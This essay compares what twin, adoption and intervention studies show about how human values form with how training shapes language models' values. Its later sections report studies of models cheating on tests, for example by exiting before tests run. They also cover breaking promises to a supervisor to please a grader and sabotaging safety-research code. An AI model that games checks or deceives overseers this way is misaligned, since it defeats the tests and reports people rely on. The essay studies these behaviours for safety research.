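For depression, the average correlations are 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. The difference of 0.20 is half the genetic share, so heritability is 0.40. Subtracting that from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.05 for the shared environment. The remaining 0.55 covers whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ, including luck, illness, random variation in brain development and measurement error.

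The estimate for shared environment is the least certain, because the formula doubles any error in the correlation between fraternal twins. A study of 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs that estimates the effect at 0.05 can't rule out a true value of zero or 0.17.

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population comes from genetic differences, not how much the trait depends on genes. In *Heritability*, Byrnes points out that genes give people two arms, yet the number of arms has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. Similarly, brain circuits that nearly everyone has could be essential to human kindness yet add nothing to its heritability.

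### What twins and adoptees show about values

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, combined virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits. The formulas above, applied to some of their average correlations, give these shares:

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Everything else |
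|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Depression | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The studies' own estimates for all traits average 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for the shared environment. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers dropping the shared environment from their model when its estimate is negative. If half of all studies found −0.1 by chance and half found +0.1, recording the negative results as zero would raise the average from its true value of zero to 0.05.

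Social values stand out for their low heritability and large shared-environment effect. Religion probably accounts for some of this, since most people keep the religious affiliation they grew up with. Byrnes calls this "setting defaults" and cites a similar finding that the home strongly affected which political party people supported but not how liberal or conservative they were. Couples also tend to resemble each other in outlook, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the twin model assumes. The extra likeness is then mistakenly counted as an effect of the home.

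Studies of kindness find that the home's influence fades early. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. The twins' shared environment accounted for 47% of the differences in helpful and considerate behaviour at age two but only 3% at age seven, while the share due to genetic differences rose from 32% to 61%. The estimate for shared environment at age two may be too high because the same parent rated both twins.

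Zakharin and Bates (2023) studied the moral attitudes of about 2,000 adult twins and estimated heritability at 49% for concern about harm and fairness, and 66% for concern about loyalty, authority and purity. These figures are high partly because the method removes some measurement error. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) attributed about two thirds of the difference in callousness between very callous seven-year-olds and other children to genetic differences.

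Adoption studies allow for more parental influence. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues reported on 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. For most of the seven political attitudes studied, parents influenced their children through the home as well as through genes. The home's influence was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, which conflicts with the finding about ideology that Byrnes cites.

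In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 adopted toddlers. Antisocial behaviour in the birth mothers predicted callous behaviour in the children, though the mothers had little or no contact with them. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement. This suggests that parenting can reduce an inherited risk, but a toddler who responds warmly may also attract more praise. Byrnes criticises another adoption study for overlooking the possibility that parents were reacting to callous children rather than making them callous.

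### How far to trust the twin estimates

Critics of the twin method often object that parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Researchers have tested this objection by studying parents who were mistaken about which kind of twins they had, and the results broadly support the method.

Combinations of genes are a bigger problem. Fraternal twins share half of the genes that vary between people, but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes. If a trait depends on particular combinations, fraternal twins will be less alike than the model predicts, and the estimate for the shared environment will be too low. This may explain the slightly negative figure for personality. It would also explain why *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Estimates made directly from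 DNA are usually lower still, as the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer notes in *Missing Heritability Revisited*.

Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, raises another problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*. Suppose strict homes make bold children more considerate and shy children less so. Strictness would then affect every child, but its average effect would be zero. Identical twins would react to it alike and fraternal twins often wouldn't, so a twin study would count the whole effect as genetic. Byrnes cites an adoption study that looked for such interactions in education and found none, though this doesn't rule them out for values.

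The exact heritability of most values is therefore uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the shared environment plays a small role in adult personality, because adoption studies also find this, and gene combinations don't distort their results the way they distort those of twin studies.

### A small share of a narrow range

A share of variance makes an effect look smaller than it is. If the shared environment accounts for 0.05 of the variance in a trait, the effects of different homes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22 standard deviations of the trait. Someone from a home two standard deviations better than average would score about 0.45 standard deviations higher on the trait, which is hard to see in one person but important across a population.

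The share also depends on which homes are in the sample. An experience that happens to a fraction $p$ of children, and shifts a trait by $d$ standard deviations, adds this much to the variance:

$$p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

If one child in a thousand grows up under severe neglect, and this shifts the child's social development by one standard deviation, the neglect adds only 0.1% to the variance in social development across all children. An experience that every child has adds nothing, however large its effect. Byrnes therefore applies the rule that parenting matters little only to fairly common middle-class child-rearing, and not to extreme neglect, new technologies, or skills that hardly any parent has. As an example of such a skill, he suggests that an adoptive father who is a gifted psychotherapist might greatly reduce his child's later risk of depression without leaving any trace in twin studies.

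Twin studies also sample few cultures. A third of the studies that Polderman and colleagues collected used American twins, while 5% used twins from Asia, 0.5% from South America and 0.2% from Africa. Twins in any one study usually grow up in the same society, so whatever that society teaches everyone changes their average but not the differences among them.

### Experiments that changed children's surroundings

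Experiments can show what an unusual environment would do, which twin studies can't. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in 2000, moved a randomly chosen half of a group of institutionalised Romanian infants to foster families. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) tested a German programme that gives schoolchildren a mentor. Alexander Cappelen, John List and colleagues (2020) studied children near Chicago who had won places in a preschool or a parenting programme by lottery. *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao, 2019) studied what happened when elite private schools in Delhi had to admit poor children.

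| Study | Children | Change | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucharest | 136, aged 6 to 31 months | Foster family instead of institution | 49% securely attached at age 3½, against 18% | Boys less callous at 12 |
| Kosse and colleagues | 590, mostly aged 7 to 9 | Offer of a mentor for a year | Prosociality up by 0.27 standard deviations | Still higher two years after mentoring ended |
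| Cappelen and colleagues | About 300, aged 3 to 4 | Preschool or parenting programme | Preschool made children more egalitarian | Found at ages 7 to 8 |
| Rao | Over 2,300 pupils in 17 schools | Poor classmates | Rich pupils gave 44% more to a poor stranger | Unknown, as pupils were still at school |

The Bucharest project is the only one of the four to study conditions far outside the range of homes in twin studies. In the institutions, one caregiver often looked after a dozen infants. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) found that foster care reduced callousness in boys but not in girls. The benefit seemed to depend on how well caregivers responded when a child was upset. An effect in only one sex could be chance, so this is weaker evidence than the early difference in attachment. But many children in the comparison group also left the institutions later, which would make the benefit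 of foster care look smaller than it was.

The German mentors, mostly university students, spent about one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. Each pair met about 23 times on average. The measure of prosociality combined real choices about sharing, a questionnaire on trust, and the mother's account of how the child treated others. Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which may have influenced their answers.

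Offering children from disadvantaged homes a mentor raised their prosociality by 0.27 standard deviations and closed the gap between them and children from better-off homes. Only 74% of the families offered a mentor got one. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the effect on children who had a mentor was about 0.37 standard deviations. Both figures are larger than the 0.22 in the example above, so a year of occasional time with a mentor can matter more than a typical difference between homes, even if homes explain only 5% of the variance.

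In 2007, Delhi's government ordered 395 private schools to keep a fifth of their places for children from poor households. The order covered only new pupils, so older year groups stayed entirely rich, and a few schools were exempt or complied a year late. Rao could therefore separate the effect of poor classmates from differences between schools and between year groups. Having poor classmates raised the share of rich pupils who volunteered for a charity by 13 percentage points, from 24%. In another test, pupils picked partners for a relay race, and when the prize was small, almost a third chose a slower rich child over a faster poor one. Having had poor classmates reduced the share who did so by 12 percentage points.

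Rich pupils with poor classmates also gave 24% more to other rich children, mainly because more of them split the money equally. They seem to have learned something about fairness in general, not just sympathy for the poor. Some schools assigned study partners by alphabetical order of first name, so it was a matter of chance which rich pupils worked with a poor child. Having a poor study partner could account for 38% of the extra generosity towards the poor, so personal contact explains much of the effect, though teachers may also have talked more about fairness in mixed classes.

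Cappelen and colleagues found that two well-meant programmes affected children's values differently. Children who had been to preschool cared more about equal shares, while those whose parents had taken a parenting course cared more about the total amount everyone received. An environment can therefore shape values in ways its designers did not intend.

### Differences between societies

Societies vary much more than the homes in a typical twin study. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money with another, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies around 2000. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer 40% to 50%. Offers were higher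 in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation with people outside their families.

Some of this variation comes from how people understood the game. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. The Orma of Kenya recognised a related game as their own custom of collecting money for a village project, and contributed generously. People with similar values may therefore act differently because they understand the same situation differently.

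Studies of children help show when differences between societies arise. Bailey House and colleagues (2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. Young children in all six were about equally willing to share at a cost to themselves. From middle childhood on, their sharing became more like that of adults in their own society. This is consistent with children learning from the surrounding culture, though it doesn't separate the effect of parents from that of friends, schools and markets.

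Attitudes can also change faster than genes. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 68% in 2025. A twin study done in either year could have found the same heritability and would not have shown the change.

### Miller's charge and the replies

Miller cites genetic evidence to argue that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view. In *The heritability of human values*, Miller listed a wide range of heritable values, including political, moral, religious and sexual ones. Miller also argued that heritability should fall with age if genes acted only before birth and experience shaped people afterward. But for many traits it rises. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

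Pope answered that reward circuits act throughout life. A program behaves randomly when reinforcement learning begins, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function as training continues. Byrnes makes the same case in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, arguing that lifetime learning by reinforcement naturally leads to heritable personalities. People are born with somewhat different reward functions. As they move house, change jobs and meet new people, they try out many ways of living and settle into the ones that suit them. A child born to enjoy solitude may be sociable in a busy household and still become a solitary adult.

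Byrnes contrasts this continuous learning with the idea that children learn something and then get stuck with it. This does happen with some things, such as regional accents and certain phobias, but he thinks the fading of parents' influence and rapid cultural change both show that it doesn't happen with most values. One reader replied that a lifetime may be too short to explore everything a person might find rewarding, so early surroundings can have a lasting effect by determining where someone starts.

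Byrnes also explains why parents have so little power over a child's values. They can praise good behaviour a few times a day, but they can't see the child's thoughts, and the child may not enjoy the praise. Meanwhile, a child who enjoys defiance gets an internal reward from each defiant thought, perhaps thousands of times a day.

These replies deal well with the rise in heritability. The remaining dispute is about how much genes can specify. Miller argued that evolution can build in something like a fear of death, citing jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that help them detect predators from behind. Turner agreed that evolution had made people afraid in many dangerous situations, but did not agree that genes could target the learned concept of death.

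Heritability figures can't settle this, because they don't show how genes have their effect. One commenter noted that playing basketball is probably heritable, but mostly because height is. Genes might likewise affect political attitudes through reward circuits, the way a person learns, or content in the cortex at birth. Miller's evidence refutes a theory in which everyone has the same reward circuits, but Pope doesn't hold that theory.

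### From children to training runs

If we divide human learning into a learning algorithm, a reward function and a training environment, genetic differences between people roughly correspond to differences in the learning algorithm and reward function. The match is loose because genes also affect people through their bodies and through how others treat them. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starved and bullied red-haired children, where genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. Heritability therefore probably overstates how much of the variation between people comes from differences in their learning algorithms and reward functions.

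Two training runs with the same code and reward function are like identical twins, who share their genes. Any difference between the runs must come from the data or from chance, such as the random starting weights. In people, around half of the variation in a trait is often left over for chance and measurement error. A developer who trains one model on each of two datasets could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

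Training data can also differ far more than homes do. Suppose the shares for depression above, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55, applied to some value, and that the range of environments became wider while everything else stayed the same:

| Range of environments, compared with ordinary homes | Variance from environment | Its share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.05 | 5% |
| 3 times as wide | 0.45 | 32% |
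| 5 times as wide | 1.25 | 57% |
| 10 times as wide | 5.00 | 84% |

The calculation assumes that effects keep growing in proportion, which nobody has shown for values. Still, it shows why training data could strongly affect a model's values even though differences between ordinary homes explain only a small share of the variation in people's values. Swapping one broad collection of web text for another is like moving a child between two ordinary homes, and may change a model's values very little. Text that teaches something the usual collections lack could change the model's values a lot.

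Upbringing has lasting effects on choices that a person would otherwise never discover, which Byrnes calls "seeding ideas". For example, hardly anyone would think of moving to Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, unless they had grown up there. A parent's advice about lying or showing off may make little difference, because by adulthood everyone has had many chances to try these and find out whether they like them. The training text that shapes an AI's values might likewise be text that shows it something it would rarely encounter otherwise. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' pretraining may have worked in this way, by showing a kind of AI behaviour that is rare in ordinary text.

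Language models are probably shaped more by their data than children are by their parents, since children choose whom to copy and a model in pretraining doesn't. Developers also choose what the model is rewarded for, though, like parents, they have trouble rewarding thoughts as well as actions. Parents' weak influence on their children is therefore better evidence about long reinforcement learning than about pretraining.

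The human evidence suggests that in reinforcement learning, changes to the reward will matter more the longer training goes on, while the effects of earlier data will fade. Early data should keep its influence mainly where the reward favours neither of two behaviours or the model never tries the alternative. If developers stop training early and keep the weights fixed, the fading stops, much as it would for a person who never left home.

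Researchers could test whether early training loses its influence on a model's values, as upbringing does in people, by pretraining models on two different sets of text and then training copies of each with one of two reward functions. Running each of the four combinations several times would show how much the results vary by chance. If models resemble people in this respect, the differences due to pretraining text should shrink as reinforcement continues, while those due to the reward should grow. If the differences due to text stay the same even when the reward clearly favours one side, early values last in models, and the choice of pretraining text would matter more than human upbringing suggests.

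## What rewarded behaviour teaches people and language models

A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to like sharing, to like praise, or to think of herself as a generous person. The same praise could teach any of these, and what she does once it stops will depend on which she learned. The same uncertainty matters for AI, because a model that has learned to pursue good scores may behave well only when it detects signs that it is being scored.

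### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that learners trained by reward don't usually end up wanting reward above all. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward mostly strengthens thoughts about friends and pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought too, and they might gradually come to care about reward itself. Turner accepts that some people do, but expects this motive to be weaker than others and to develop later.

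A simple learning rule shows why. Suppose a robot decides whether to pick up a piece of rubbish by adding up the considerations in favour. If it picks the rubbish up, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(r-b)\,(1-\pi)\,x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of consideration $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if that consideration was in play and 0 if not, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward, $\pi$ is the probability that the robot would pick up the rubbish, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the robot was responding only to the sight of rubbish, only that weight grows. The thought "this will earn reward" has $x_i = 0$, so its weight doesn't change. Turner asks why anyone would expect the robot to start pursuing reward, when nobody expects a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls.

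This argument can fail if the robot does predict reward. Both considerations then influence its choice every time, so by the same rule both weights grow equally. If the robot later finds a way to earn reward without touching the rubbish, only the thought of reward influences that choice, and only that weight grows.

A language model has read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement begins, whereas a baby drinking juice knows nothing about reward circuits. The model is therefore much more likely to be able to think about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay didn't analyse. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning. A program such as MuZero, which searches for moves with high predicted reward, pursues reward in a more literal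 sense.

Turner gives two further reasons for doubt. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it, such as seeking the top right corner in the maze example. And a robot that already cares about tidying would see that pressing its reward button could change what it cares about, so it would not press it.

Pope makes a similar point with the example of people who refuse to press a button that would give them endless pleasure but kill a relative. Pope considers people misaligned with their reward circuits in the sense that, when their situation changes, they keep acting on values they learned earlier, even though this predictably brings them less reward than they could get. People who refuse the button are misaligned in this sense, and their misalignment protects the relative.

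### When the reward is within reach

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience they like while they float in a tank. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84% of students said that a person should not connect to it. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, only about half wanted to leave. Much of the reluctance to connect may therefore be attachment to the life one already has, which is roughly what Pope's definition describes, but the same attachment would also lead people already in the machine to stay.

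Experiments on brain stimulation show what happens once a learner discovers that it can trigger reward directly. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. One rat pressed it about 7,500 times in twelve hours. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press either for food or for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation and starved. However, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had found in 1964 that rats with constant access to both kept eating and maintained their weight. So stimulation didn't simply remove the rats' other motives, though it could fatally override hunger when they had little time to eat.

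The human cases are few, and all the patients were ill. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man who used a device to stimulate his own brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff took it away. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation, and the work is now notorious. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had a brain electrode implanted for chronic pain. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back.

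She asked for help, which she would have had no reason to do if she had come to want only the stimulation. She still held her older values, but her desire for the stimulation often overrode them, so her case fits neither simple account. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that such stimulation may produce wanting without much pleasure, because partly separate brain systems control the two. Pressing a lever thousands of times is therefore weak evidence that a person or a rat values pleasure.

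Studies of drug use have much larger samples. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) and Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used American surveys to estimate what share of people who try a drug become dependent on it.

| Drug | Users who had become dependent, 1994 study | Users expected to become dependent in their lifetime, 2011 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | – |
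| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ partly because the later survey left out people who had smoked only a few cigarettes. For every other drug, most users never became dependent, which supports Turner's view that contact with a strong reward doesn't automatically make it a person's main goal. But price, law and limited supply reduce drug use, and people who expect to become addicted may never start. The figures therefore probably understate how many users would become dependent if the reward were free and always available.

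Surroundings matter too. Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam became addicted to narcotics there, but only about 5% of those became addicted again within a year of coming home. For most of them, friends, daily routine and access to heroin had all changed at once.

Turner's essay advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. This is sensible but hard to follow in training, because a model in effect presses the button each time it passes a test by cheating. After thousands of such episodes, the model is more like the patient with the dial than a person deciding whether to press for the first time.

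### What language models do for a good score

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, and current models do it often. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

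The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others. This suggests that training methods affect cheating more than ability alone does. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

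Cheating still doesn't show that a model wants reward. It may have learned a trick, such as skipping difficult tests, that it applies without considering its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. If the model cares about the score, its behaviour should shift towards what it believes the grader rewards.

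The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that was impossible without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The researchers used two early versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, before any safety training.

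| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The opposing authority is important because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. The team also put the beliefs into the weights instead of the prompt, because models often recognise a stated preference as a test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because that is what graders will reward.

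The same thing happened with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. As a check, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority for all three on short programming tasks.

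*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model to cheat made it much more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It rose far less in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The learning rule above would predict this, since only the thought of reward is involved in a successful cheat.

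Evidence from inside models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks it can exploit differently from tasks it can't, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. OpenAI also found that, during some training of this kind, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how they would be graded or overseen.

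Turner defines a reward optimiser as a learner that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A late version of o3 made this choice when a user asked for an odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers; the model answered 4. But the team picked that transcript for its clarity, and the method doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

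Turner was right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal. But the expectation that reward would stay a minor motive looks doubtful for language models that are heavily reinforced on tasks they can cheat on. Evidence from people who had already tried the reward would have suggested something similar.

### Payment, praise and character

How a learner understands a rewarded act also affects what it learns from the reward. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during ordinary play and watched from behind a one-way mirror.

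| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected the award | 8.6% |
| Surprised by the award | 18.1% |
| No award | 16.7% |

If reward simply strengthened whatever came before it, both groups with certificates should have drawn more. The paper's explanation is that children who drew to get an award concluded that the award was why they drew, while children who got it as a surprise had no such reason to doubt that they liked drawing.

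One small study is weak evidence, and psychologists have argued over the effect for decades. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and found no general harm from rewards, except when people expected a material reward just for doing a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments that divided rewards into finer categories. The figures below are effects, in standard deviations, on how much people later chose to do the activity.

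| Reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected, for finishing | −0.36 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 |
| Material but unexpected | about 0 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko answered in 2001 that rewards increase people's interest in tasks they find dull, because they have little interest to lose. Critics also point out that most of these experiments measure a few minutes of free choice after a single session. A child who ignores the pens for a while may just be disappointed that the certificates have stopped.

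The two camps agree that expected material rewards tend to reduce interest in activities people already enjoy and that praise tends to increase it, though Deci and colleagues found little benefit from praise in children. So the same act can teach different things depending on the apparent reason for doing it, but the effects are moderate and depend on the details.

Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) tested whether the way an adult explains a child's good deed affects the child's later generosity. Children won tokens in a game and gave some to poor children. An adult then told some of them that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they must be the kind of person who likes to help. Both remarks led to more giving in the same game. But among children of about eight, those who heard the remark about their character were also more generous in other situations, such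 as collecting craft materials for children in hospital.

The advantage depended on age. Neither remark had much effect on how children of about five behaved in new situations, and both worked about equally well for ten-year-olds. One explanation is that five-year-olds don't yet think of themselves as having lasting traits, while ten-year-olds can infer a trait from praise for the act. If so, talking about character works only on a learner that already has a concept of character and applies it to itself.

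### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Language models can also generalise from one kind of act to a whole character. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of code with security holes that users hadn't asked for. The model then gave bad answers on unrelated subjects, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of chosen questions, while the original model never did. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

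They also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users explained they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Emergent misalignment almost disappeared. Since the code was identical, the difference came from what the request implied about whoever wrote the code.

Betley's models learned by imitation. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The team taught a model several ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either synthetic documents or the prompt. One cheat was to end the program before any tests ran, which the system recorded as a pass. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheats.

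As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in all the other tests. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals. In a test where it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

The team then tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, for example because it would help the developers find flaws in their tests. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Anthropic compared this to the party game Mafia, in which players are expected to lie to their friends and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

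Three later projects tested parts of this outside Anthropic, with mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes AISI's attempt to repeat the study with open models. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let models discover cheats for themselves on a wider range of tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail.

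| Study | Models | Did cheating spread to other misconduct? | Did giving permission help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Claude model | Yes, on every test | Yes, by 75–90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (two sizes), GPT-OSS (two sizes) | Sometimes | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Hardly at all | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes |

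Misbehaviour rates in the AISI study varied widely between tests. The worst model misbehaved in about 15% of cases overall, but in 71% on one test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The study is weak evidence against inoculation because it tested the method on only one small model, and the low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret, as a reader noted and one of the study's authors agreed.

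Jose and Stastny's result is better evidence for it, because they repeated each condition five times. Models that cheated without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov's null result is harder to explain away. Their models found many ways to cheat and used them on new tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet GPT-OSS and Kimi both scored close to zero on the misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then told a model in the strongest terms that cheating was evil, while still rewarding it for cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the model showed no wider misconduct. The two models aren't immune to broad misalignment, because both developed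 it when trained by imitation.

The two teams disagree about how training on more varied cheats affects a model. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model taught only three cheats just memorises them, and that more variety would teach it a general disposition to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that variety teaches a model a collection of tricks that aren't tied to a single identity. Their results support this view, but their training may also have been too short or too concentrated on software.

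The successes also call for caution because common fixes can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports. Anthropic had a similar experience with safety training on conversations. A low score after inoculation is reassuring only about situations like those in the tests.

These results resemble Grusec and Redler's more than Lepper's. Lepper measured whether children kept drawing, and the inoculated models did keep cheating. Grusec and Redler measured whether one kind of act led to others. Golechha and colleagues describe emergent misalignment in nearly the same terms, as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". They add that many open models have a weak sense of self and often can't name themselves, which might explain why misconduct spread less in them. If so, those models are like the five-year-olds, but nobody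 has shown that a sense of self makes the difference in either case.

### Shared learning or borrowed psychology

The similarity has two possible explanations. People and networks may generalise from rewarded acts in similar ways because of how they learn. Or a model may behave like a person because it was trained on so much writing about people, including many stories in which someone who cheats at one thing proves untrustworthy in general.

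Part of the effect can be explained without psychology. The robot's learning rule divides credit among the considerations present at the same time. Suppose cheating becomes about 98% likely once the weights in its favour add up to 4. If the only consideration present is something like "I am a cheat", its weight has to grow to 4. If permission in the prompt already contributes 3, the two weights need to grow by only 0.5 each. Without the prompt, the model is then left with a weight of 0.5 on being a cheat instead of 4.

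Similarly, rats that already know a light predicts food learn nothing about a sound added to it. The children who expected a certificate may also have attributed their drawing partly to the certificate. But the rule explains only why a new disposition would not develop, whereas the children in Lepper's study lost some of an interest they already had.

The rule also doesn't explain why cheating on a coding test is linked to framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny presume that the link comes from pretraining. To test whether text can create such a link, they trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. Rewarding the model for cheating then made its answers to ethical questions more consequentialist. Without the documents, learning to cheat made no meaningful difference to those answers. So text can determine which traits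 a model picks up when it is rewarded for an act.

Text was much less effective at removing an existing link between reward hacking and misconduct. The team trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. The documents may have strengthened the link by mentioning hacking so often. They were also a tiny amount of text compared with Llama's pretraining data.

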